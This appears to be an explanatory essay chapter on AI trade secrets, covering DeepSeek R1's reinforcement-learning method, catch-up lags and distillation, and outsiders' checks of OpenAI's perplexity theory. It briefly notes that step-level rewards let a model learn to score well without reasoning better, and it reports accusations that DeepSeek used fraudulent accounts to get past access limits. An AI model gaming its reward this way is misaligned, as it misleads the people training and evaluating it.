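In January 2025, about four months after the o1 announcement, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores to o1, and published its method. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started with a model of 671 billion weights that had learned only to predict text. They gave it mathematics, programming and logic problems whose answers a program could check, and had it write 16 answers to each. A correct answer to a mathematics problem earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, with a further reward for setting out the reasoning and final answer in the required format. Training then adjusted the weights to make the better answers more likely.

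The algorithm, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each answer by comparing it with the others in its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the answer's own reward and A is its advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If 15 are correct, each correct answer's advantage is only about 0.26, since getting the problem right is no longer unusual. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, no answer stands out and the model learns nothing from that problem.

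This first stage of training used no examples of human reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to check its work and explore alternatives, much as OpenAI had described in o1. Its output mixed languages and was hard to read, so Guo and colleagues produced R1 in several further stages. They started again from the model that had learned only to predict text, fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples that were easier to read, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Later stages added ordinary requests to the problems with checkable answers.

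DeepSeek's R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000 to train, on top of about $6 million for the model it started from, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek published the weights and the method, but not its training data.

### What the announcement could have told DeepSeek

In the first version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper, translated into Chinese by Chiao (2025), in *[译][论文] DeepSeek-R1*, the DeepSeek team credited o1 with introducing the idea of improving answers by lengthening the chain of thought, and described how to do this effectively as an open question. The team therefore knew about o1, but this does not show that o1's announcement changed what they did.

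Knowing about o1 could have given Guo and colleagues a reason to persist. Their early trials used models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, which "consistently failed" to improve meaningfully on AIME. These models' answers became more repetitive as they got longer. The team saw large gains only after moving to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion weights. A team that did not know the approach could work might reasonably have stopped after the small models. The paper does not date the early trials, though, so they may have come before o1.

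The announcement also left competitors with fewer approaches to try. OpenAI had named reinforcement learning and chains of thought, and had published charts suggesting that more computation would help in both training and answering. But it had not said whether to reward the final answer or each step, or whether to search through partial answers as chess and Go programs do. In the first version of its paper, the DeepSeek team listed rewards for individual steps, reinforcement learning and search among the approaches that researchers had already explored without matching o1. The team tried all three and built R1 on reinforcement learning with rewards for final answers.

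OpenAI reported that its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the AIME problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. Few research managers would ignore a gain as large as the one from GPT-4o to o1. From the 83% and 93% scores, rivals could tell roughly how much each addition helped. All of the scores also gave them a target, and DeepSeek compared R1 with o1 test by test.

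OpenAI revealed almost nothing about which methods do not work. If it had tried and abandoned any, its rivals had to find out for themselves that those methods failed.

Earlier public work makes it hard to say how much any of this mattered. In 2022 researchers had already trained models on their own chains of thought, keeping the ones that led to correct answers. DeepSeek's researchers published GRPO early in 2024, months before o1. By the time R1 came out, rumours that OpenAI was working on this kind of training had been circulating for about a year. DeepSeek also showed a preview of R1 only about ten weeks after the o1 announcement, so it had probably been working on something similar already. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, the preview's accuracy on AIME rose from 21% when it used fewer than 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) to 66.7% when it used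 more than 100,000, the same pattern as in OpenAI's second chart. I can't estimate the announcement's precise share of the credit, but it probably did more for the team's confidence and priorities than for its ideas.

Another possible explanation is that DeepSeek learned from the answers OpenAI's models gave, not from OpenAI's announcement. Press reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI's researchers suspected this. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek's researchers, in exchanges with the referees of the version published in *Nature*, denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that R1's base model had learned from web pages, which by then included a good deal of text written by AI.

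To test whether that text explained the result, Guo and colleagues applied their method to a small mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1 existed. The resulting model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version. The method can therefore work on a model that has never seen o1's reasoning, but this doesn't show whether the researchers would have chosen it without o1. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure that R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without them.

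OpenAI kept its method secret. After DeepSeek released R1, Sebastian Raschka, who writes the newsletter Ahead of AI, noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly how o1 worked. DeepSeek may have found the same method or a different one with similar results.

This exposes a gap in the second condition for the separability claim, that knowing the theory should bring a competitor hardly any closer to the core method. A competitor doesn't need the developer's core method if another one works as well. In the earlier example of 1,024 candidate methods, suppose 16 perform about equally well. A competitor who tries them in random order needs about 60 attempts on average to find one of the 16, but about 512 to find the developer's own. If an announcement narrows the field to 64 candidates that include all 16, the average number of attempts needed to find one of the 16 falls to about 4. The developer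 then loses nearly all of its advantage, even though its own method is still fairly safe from discovery.

### What a published method adds

The DeepSeek paper gave away much more than the o1 announcement, including which methods had failed. Guo and colleagues reported that rewarding individual steps brought little benefit for the effort, because steps are hard to define and to check, and the model can easily learn to score well without reasoning better. They also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used. This method explores possible continuations and uses a value function to decide which ones to pursue. A language model has far more possible continuations than a Go player has moves, and the team could not train an accurate enough value function.

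Some of the most useful findings are small details. PPO, an older algorithm, performed considerably worse than GRPO when one setting was at 0.95, the default in most public versions of PPO, but came close to matching GRPO when the team changed that setting to 1.0. A competitor who had tried PPO with the default might have concluded that the whole approach was poor.

Failures are easy to misread, however, and the team warned that its own did not prove that the abandoned approaches could never work. Ilya Sutskever still expects value functions to be useful (see the previous section). Early trials with models of 7 billion weights got nowhere, yet the mathematics model released in August 2024 was the same size and improved a good deal. A competitor who concluded from the early trials that models of that size could not improve would have missed the later result. Publishing a failure can therefore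 save rivals months of work or put them off something that would have worked.

The two publications had very different effects on other researchers. After September 2024 several groups tried to replicate o1, and Synthesis AI, a company that reviewed these attempts, judged R1 the greatest of them and possibly better than the original. After R1, Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that almost all work in 2025 applying reinforcement learning to language models might have drawn on it in some way. Part of this influence came from the weights, which anyone could download, rather than from the paper. Still, the difference suggests that a chart and a named direction leave most researchers with a lot to work out, even if they are enough for a well-prepared rival.

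### How long a secret lasts

A developer loses little by publishing a theory that rivals would soon have worked out anyway. Evidence on how quickly rivals catch up usually comes from the lag between closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Researchers measure this lag by taking the best open-weight model at a given time and finding when a closed model first reached the same score. If an open-weight model scores 60 in December and the first closed model to score 60 came out in August, the lag is four months.

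The estimates vary with the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability; its earlier estimate was three months. In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

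Tests with published questions, which developers can prepare for, tend to make open-weight models look closer to the frontier. *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lagged the frontier by roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The lag was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek's R1.

It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on that date. AISI's figures show the gap narrowing in cybersecurity, but Epoch AI's two estimates show no narrowing in general capability.

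These figures suggest that a technical lead in AI lasts three to ten months, but they do not measure how long a secret lasts, partly because rivals also need computing power. If a rival learns a method at once but needs four months to get enough processors and train a model, the lag is four months even though secrecy added nothing to it. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on Nvidia's H800 chips, which US export rules have barred from sale to China since 2023, so any lag in its later models may be due as much to a shortage of chips as to a shortage of ideas.

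Rivals can also catch up through distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. This can transfer an ability without revealing the method behind it. Guo and colleagues compared distillation with their own reinforcement-learning method by training two copies of an open model with 32 billion weights. The copy trained with reinforcement learning solved 47.0% of the 2024 AIME problems, while the copy trained on 800,000 examples generated with R1's help solved 72.6%. For a laboratory with a model of that size, R1's answers were more useful than R1's method, which makes OpenAI's decision to hide its raw chains of thought easier to understand.

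American companies say that this copying happens on a large scale. According to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an article by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs. Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. These accusations come from competitors, but if they are even partly right, some of the catching up would have happened no matter how little the American companies had published about their methods.

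The knowledge that leaves with staff is even harder to measure. Engineers who change employers remember what failed, and the new employer can use that knowledge without seeing any documents. Mondaq's *AI And Trade Secret Protection* gives the example of an engineer who knows which four approaches the old employer abandoned and why. It argues that this knowledge can be worth more than anything in the company's files. R1's author list marks at least four contributors who had already left the team, but outsiders can't tell what, if anything, they passed on.

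A laboratory could publish all its methods and still keep some advantages. Nathan Lambert suggested in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that closed laboratories might pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. A rival could learn this technique from a paper but would still need users to provide the feedback.

### Rediscovery by AI

All these estimates come from a period when people did most of the searching. Joshua Achiam, an AI researcher and formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, said in a lecture published on 13 November 2026 that secrecy would be a less effective defence than it has been. HeadTopics' *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない？* summarises a Japanese column about the lecture. The columnist argues that as AI automates scientific research, a company or country may be able to reach a rival's technology without stealing it, and that AI has already independently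 arrived at some unpublished scientific findings. Trade-secret law generally allows such independent discovery.

Some lawyers expect a similar change for ordinary business secrets. John F. Marsh, a trade-secrets attorney quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026), thinks that AI's ability to process huge amounts of data will make more kinds of information too easy to obtain to count as secrets. The law firm SLW argues in *Can You Actually Keep It Secret?* that AI is making it much cheaper to recover a design from the finished product, which is called reverse engineering. But a training method leaves only indirect traces in a model's answers, so it should be harder to recover this way than an ordinary program's design.

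There is good evidence that AI can turn a hint into a method. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw in the browser, the corrected code becomes public before users receive the update. The code shows where the weakness is but not how to exploit it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October 2026 GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A skilled person could have done the same with more time. If AI makes this step cheap in other fields too, publishing a direction without the method will give away much more than it did when OpenAI published its charts.

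Finding a secret with no hint is a different task, and how fast AI can do it depends on how much time and computing power it takes to check a guess. A program can test an attack on a browser in moments. A guess about how to train a model may need a large training run, and small trials can mislead, as they did when DeepSeek's smaller models failed to improve. If Sutskever is right that testing an idea often takes little computing power, rediscovery would be quicker. DeepSeek's experience suggests it would be slower, at least for methods that only work once a model is large enough.

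Faster rediscovery would also weaken, but not remove, the case for withholding a theory, because the owner would be protecting a shorter lead. Open-weight models are only three to ten months behind, so a publication that saved rivals three months could erase anywhere from about a third of a developer's lead to all of it.

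## Testing a theory when the implementation is hidden

In 2013, specialists could not judge Vicarious' claims about the brain because the only evidence was a system they could not examine. In November 2026, OpenAI put outsiders in a better position by publishing a theory of where its models' intelligence comes from, together with measurements of 13 models, while keeping its training methods secret.

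On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, published a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from compression, which for a language model means predicting text well. Within two weeks Microsoft, a research organisation and a rival developer had all used or responded to his numbers, so the post is a good test of how far outsiders can check a theory without the implementation.

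### Compression and prediction

Pachocki's theory is about pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. He thinks pretraining creates the intelligence, and later techniques such as reinforcement learning mostly draw out abilities the model already has.

The usual score for prediction is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of N tokens, it is

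L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, given all the tokens before it. Perplexity is e^L, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. Lower is better for both.

Suppose a model reads "dogs chase cats", with each word as one token, and gives "dogs" a probability of 1/8, then "chase" 1/4, then "cats" 1/2. The negative natural logarithms are 2.08, 1.39 and 0.69, so the loss is their average, 1.39, and the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

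A standard coding method can compress a word to which the model gave probability p into about log₂(1/p) bits, and a computer with the same model can decode it. The three words take 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 bits. A better model that gave them probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2 would need only 4 bits, and its perplexity would be about 2.5. Any improvement in prediction shortens the stored text by a matching amount.

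Good compression should produce intelligence, the argument goes, because a lot of text is predictable only to a reader who understands it. A model that can multiply will put a high probability on 408 after "17 × 24 =", while one that cannot will spread the probability over many numbers. A model could also do well by memorising, so developers measure loss on text they kept out of training.

A language model's loss is an average over every token, so a large change in ability may barely affect it. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on hard reasoning, and the probability a model gives those tokens rises from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by only ln(9)/1,000, or about 0.002. Most of the average comes from ordinary things such as spelling, phrasing and the layout of code.

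### What OpenAI's post contained

Pachocki matched a few loss values with the abilities that appeared around them. The perplexities in the table assume that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 | productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
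| about 0.76 | 2.1 | a later model, not named | solving open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 2.0 | future models | new abilities, not specified |

The post included a chart of all the models but nothing about their architecture, training data, algorithms or computing power. Its theory was also safe to publish by the standard of the earlier sections, because it explains what pretraining achieves but not how to do it well, and every large developer was already pretraining models to predict text.

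The numbers were more sensitive than the theory. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* said that leading laboratories usually treat such data as closely guarded trade secrets. Pachocki conceded that the numbers would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more, since he was also proposing that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity. A competitor could learn from the chart how far ahead OpenAI was and that large gains from pretraining were still possible, but not how to achieve them.

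The theory's main prediction is hard to test. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but he wrote that he does not know what they will be and that perhaps nobody is testing for them today. New abilities have been appearing every few months, so almost any outcome in that range would seem to confirm his prediction. He also accepted that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A more testable prediction would name an ability and the loss at which it should appear, so that the theory could be shown wrong.

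### What outsiders did with the numbers

Microsoft ran the most direct check. Its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, announced that MAI-2 Base, Microsoft's pretrained model, had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set. OpenAI had given permission, and the two companies use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, so Suleyman could compare the score directly with OpenAI's. He said MAI-2 Base was roughly comparable to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the statement in his newsletter, thezvi.

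Microsoft's result shows that a model trained by another company can be placed on OpenAI's scale. It does not confirm OpenAI's own figures, since Microsoft scored only its own model. The result could also lead to a proper test of the theory. If loss largely determines ability, MAI-2 Base should end up about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol after similar further training. If it ended up much weaker, Pachocki would have to explain why. He might point to the later training or to the test set, which consists of OpenAI's own code and may suit OpenAI's models better.

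The strongest challenge came from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agreed that loss is "an excellent research tool" and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable because it does not depend on reinforcement learning. IT之家's report on the reply, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one number.

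| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Kaplan found the same pattern in Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

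These figures show that loss alone does not determine what a finished model can do, but Pachocki did not claim that it does. He lists among the measure's weaknesses that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases ability without reducing perplexity. He could reply that o1 and o3 only draw out ability that was already latent in a base model like GPT-4o's. If so, GPT-4.5 may have had more latent ability than o3 but never had the training to show it.

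This reply could explain away almost any mismatch. Latent ability shows only when somebody draws it out, so a defender can always blame a disappointing score on poor elicitation. A fair test would give the same further training to several base models with different losses and check whether the models with lower losses scored higher. Running that test on OpenAI's models would require the base models, which OpenAI does not release.

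Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 in Kaplan's table is a rough substitute. Neither model uses the long chains of thought that o1 and o3 use, so the comparison partly removes the effect of reasoning training. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower and its score is 10 points higher, as the theory predicts. But this is only one pair, and GPT-4.5 is newer, so better training could account for some of the difference.

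Outsiders can check some of the capability scores. On the public version of the index, Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.67 and o3 at 147.06, with a 90% range of 145.34 to 148.51 for o3. The o1 scores nearly agree, while Anthropic's 149 for o3 is slightly above Epoch AI's range. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version of the index adds many internal benchmarks, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Readers can confirm that o3 is stronger than o1 but cannot reproduce Kaplan's exact numbers.

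Another outsider, Ivanov, used only open-weight models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, he took 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion weights, and measured the loss himself. He used text newer than any of the models' training data and adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a formula that predicted each model's capability score from the loss of its base model and the release date of the finished one.

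The date matters because loss and ability both improve over time. Mowshowitz had asked how much of the link between them was "everything is always improving". If date alone explained the scores, adding loss to the formula would not help much, but loss and date together accounted for about 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. So roughly half of the progress (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) came from something other than better prediction.

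This is probably the best evidence on the theory so far. It fits a modest version, in which compression accounts for much of models' capability, and counts against any version in which compression accounts for nearly all of it. The two influences are hard to separate with 19 models over 18 months, because newer models tend to have lower losses. Ivanov was also unsure that the result would carry over to closed models.

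He also noted that a model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text with a Z in it, yet it could otherwise be extremely capable. The example is artificial, but it shows that a model can predict badly in a trivial way without being unintelligent, so the theory has to be about the kinds of prediction that developers normally train for.

### The change of pace in 2026

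In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used OpenAI's chart to measure how quickly pretraining was improving. They fitted a line with one bend to the losses by release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The bend came in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before it and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast.

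Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. The ratio between the rates depends on how one draws the line, and METR gives a range of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

If lower loss means more intelligence, a sharp fall in loss should bring a sharp rise in ability. According to Techkoll, a METR research note of 5 December found no matching change of pace in two combined scores, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index. METR's researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as those in a long chain of thought. Improving that skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes.

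To illustrate the explanation with invented numbers, suppose ability rises by 15 points a year. In 2025, 2 points come from lower loss and 13 from better use of extra tokens, while in 2026, 12 come from lower loss and 3 from better use of tokens. The index shows no bend, even though the loss falls much faster in 2026. Mowshowitz's reading of the chart fits the first half of this explanation. He saw little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concluded that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from training after pretraining.

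Other explanations are possible. A one-point gain on a capability index may not reflect the same gain in ability at every level, so a real jump could look like steady progress. Or the bend in the loss could come from how OpenAI measured it. METR calls its explanation a hypothesis, and its notes get less review than its reports. To decide between the explanations, somebody would have to score OpenAI's base models under controlled conditions, such as the same limit on output tokens.

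### What outsiders could not check

OpenAI's test set is a fixed snapshot of code from its own codebase. Only outsiders with OpenAI's permission, such as Microsoft, can read it. The company chose it because its researchers rely on it more than any other set. That is a sensible reason, but it means most outsiders can't check for several possible errors.

One problem is noise. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admitted that the test set is small. Suppose the loss on a single token has a standard deviation of 2. With a million independent tokens, the average would have a standard error of 2/√1,000,000, or 0.002. With 10,000 tokens it would be 0.02, which is more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Comparisons between models are more reliable than this, because all the models are tested on the same text and much of the error cancels. But without knowing the size of the set, readers cannot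 tell whether small steps on the chart reflect real differences.

A later model's loss could also fall because of leakage, which has nothing to do with general intelligence. Even if OpenAI kept these exact files out of training, the model could have learned from newer versions of them or from public code that OpenAI's engineers had copied into them. There is no evidence that this happened, but only OpenAI can check.

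The choice of code as the test could also matter. Mowshowitz reported that the philosopher Toby Ord feared the chart's shape was an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubted but could not rule out. One version of the objection, which Ivanov took up, is that recent models do better on code because they train more heavily on it. Ivanov compared losses on code, web pages and other text for the open-weight models he tested and found that the choice made little difference. His result makes the objection less likely but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI's models, whose training data may have changed in a different way. Pachocki himself warned that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

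Changing the tokenizer can also change the loss per token when the model has not improved. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 270 nats on a 1,000-byte file. If one tokenizer splits the file into 300 tokens, the loss per token is 270/300 = 0.90. If another splits it into 250 longer tokens, it is 270/250 = 1.08. Dividing by bytes instead gives about 0.39 bits per byte in both cases, which is why Suleyman thinks laboratories may need to report bits per byte in future.

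OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz noted a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a vocabulary about twice as large, so it usually divides text into fewer tokens. Without a correction, GPT-4o and later models would look slightly worse relative to GPT-4 than they really are. The tokenizer change would then account for some of the flat stretch before 2026, and METR's factor of seven would be too high. OpenAI could settle the matter by saying whether the chart includes a correction.

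Nobody, including OpenAI, knows how low the loss can go. Some of what people write is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero. A fall from 0.82 to 0.76 removes 27% of the avoidable loss (0.06 out of 0.22) if the floor on this test set is 0.60, but only about 12% if the floor is 0.30. The floor matters for the theory because Pachocki expects small gains near it to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. Outsiders with the test set could at least study how predictable the code in it is.

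The reason progress sped up is the hardest thing to check. Pachocki attributed the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to AI automating the work, though he added that AI had already made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models. The division matters because an acceleration caused by AI could reinforce itself. The chart is consistent with any division, because the same loss could come from more computing power, better data or an algorithm that an AI invented.

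Anthropic's disclosures help a little. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, some far less, and that algorithms account for much of the recent gain. OpenAI has not published the equivalent figures for the models on its chart, and the same may not be true of them. METR found that Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and warned that the two series are not directly comparable because they use different data. The last three models on Anthropic's chart, from August, September and November 2026, are unreleased, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) pointed out, so outsiders cannot test them.

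### A law that other researchers could correct

If OpenAI had published the computing power behind each point, outsiders could have used a scaling law, fitted to the results of many training runs, to estimate how much of the fall in loss came from added computing power. Suppose the law predicts that ten times the computing power cuts the loss by 10%. If a model's predecessor had a loss of 0.90, the model should reach about 0.81 with ten times the computing power. If it reached 0.76, the remaining 0.05 would need another explanation, such as a better algorithm.

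Scaling laws can be wrong, and the history of the most influential one shows how researchers find such mistakes. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, then working with OpenAI, and colleagues published scaling laws for language models, including one for dividing a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training text. The computing power needed is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the weights) multiplied by the number of tokens, so under a fixed limit a larger model must be trained on less text.

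Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters grows in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.73, which favoured very large models trained on relatively little text. By this rule, a developer with 100 times the compute should use about 29 times the parameters (100^0.73) and only about 3.5 times the text.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that the best number of parameters grew roughly as the square root of the computing power, so 100 times the computing power called for about 10 times the parameters and 10 times the text. With that increase, a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text would go to about 29 billion parameters and 70 billion tokens under the 2020 law, but to 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens under the 2022 law.

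Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law by building a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had used roughly the same amount of computation to train four times as many parameters on about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla performed better on a wide range of tasks, indicating that developers had been building models too large for their data.

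Because the 2020 paper described its experiments, the later team could look for the reason its own exponent was different. Hoffmann and colleagues could see that the 2020 team had handled the length of training differently. They pointed in particular to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights and which developers usually lower as training ends. They thought the learning rate schedule should match the length of each run, and that the earlier work had not allowed for this. Other choices could also have shifted the exponent, such as how the 2020 team counted parameters and how small many of its models were, but anyone with enough computing power could test these explanations by varying one choice at a time.

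The 2022 paper also needed correcting. DeepMind did not release all its training results, but the paper's charts showed many of them. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues read the data points off the charts and refitted one of the paper's formulas. The published coefficients fit the points poorly, and the stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required hundreds of thousands of training runs. The new fit agreed with the other two methods in the paper, so the paper's advice to increase parameters and text at similar rates still held.

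### Which errors need the implementation

Besiroglu and colleagues needed only the data to find a mistake in the step from data to formula. Kaplan's reply to Pachocki and METR's fitted line also required only a few published numbers and no knowledge of how OpenAI trains its models. Outsiders can therefore check a developer's reasoning fairly thoroughly when it publishes measurements along with a theory, but not when it publishes only the conclusion, as Vicarious did in 2013.

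Finding a mistake in the measurements requires access to the test, but usually not to the training method. OpenAI could publish the size of its test set, the tokenizer used for each model and the loss in bits per byte without telling competitors how to lower the loss. It could also score its models on recent public text, as Ivanov did with open-weight models, so that others could at least inspect the text. Readers would still have to trust OpenAI to run the tests honestly, unless it could prove the results without revealing the model.

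Outsiders can discover that a theory's prediction is wrong without seeing the implementation, but they may not be able to find out why. Suppose that Kaplan and colleagues had published only the exponent 0.73 in 2020 and kept their experiments secret. Hoffmann's team could still have trained its 400 models and found that 0.5 worked better, because a scaling law is meant to hold for many models and anyone can train some. But the two teams would have had no way to explain their conflicting results. OpenAI could have replied that its law held for its own models, trained in its own way, and nobody outside could have shown otherwise.

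The compression theory could end up in the same position. If outsiders found that lower loss did little to improve the abilities of other companies' models, OpenAI could say that those companies had drawn out less of what their models had learned. Only someone with access to OpenAI's base models and later training could test that answer. Pachocki's account of the 2026 acceleration is even harder for outsiders to test because it concerns one company's history, so results from other people's models can't contradict it.

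## Ways to prove a claim without revealing the method

Most readers of OpenAI's chart had to trust the company's measurements, because only OpenAI had both the models and the test set. A developer can give outsiders stronger evidence without revealing its method. It can seal a forecast before it knows the result, let someone else hold the test questions, publish answers that a computer can check, or prove mathematically that a hidden system passed a test.

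### Forecasts sealed in advance

A forecast is more convincing when people know it was made before the result. But if the developer published it early, competitors would learn how much the developer expects from its next model. The developer can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the forecast, which keeps the forecast private and lets the developer prove later what it was.

A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length. The standard function SHA-256 gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one digit gives a completely different string. Nobody has published a practical way to recover a file from its SHA-256 string or to find two files that share one. Publishing the string therefore commits the author to the file without showing it to anyone.

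Suppose a laboratory trains three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power and gets losses of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.82. The formula L = 0.5 + 0.5 × C^(−0.097), where C is the computing power, fits all three. Each tenfold increase removes a fifth of the loss above 0.5. For a planned model with 100,000 units, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.664. The laboratory then takes four steps:

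1. It writes "the final loss on test set T will be 0.664, give or take 0.005" in a file and adds a long random number.
2. It publishes the file's hash somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
3. It trains the model and measures the loss.
4. It publishes the file, including the random number, so that anyone can hash it and compare the strings.

The random number matters because without it a competitor could hash the same sentence with every loss from 0.000 to 2.000 and quickly find the match. Readers learn that the forecast is at least as old as the hash, but nothing about the small models, the formula or the training method.

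A laboratory could still cheat. If experts thought any loss between 0.62 and 0.72 equally likely, a single forecast with a margin of 0.005 either way would have a 10% chance of succeeding by luck. A laboratory that secretly sealed ten forecasts, at 0.625, 0.635 and so on up to 0.715, would be certain to have a correct one and could reveal only that one. It could also wait to publish the hash until training was nearly over, or stop training when the loss reached the forecast. And because it measures the final loss itself, it could report a false one, which the hash would not help anyone detect.

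OpenAI made a claim of this kind, without a commitment, in its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4. It reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code by fitting a formula to models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. In the report's chart, GPT-4 was almost exactly on the curve. The report did not give the model's size, computing power or training method. Outsiders saw the forecast and the result together, seven months after training ended in August 2022. A hash of the forecast, published before training began, would have shown that the forecast came first. OpenAI could have the order wrong without lying, since people who try several formulas can easily come to remember the successful one as their forecast.

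Scientists in the seventeenth century used anagrams to keep a discovery secret and still be able to show later that they had it first. In 1676 the English natural philosopher Robert Hooke published the letters "ceiiinosssttuv". Two years later he revealed that they spelled *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"), the law of springs now named after him.

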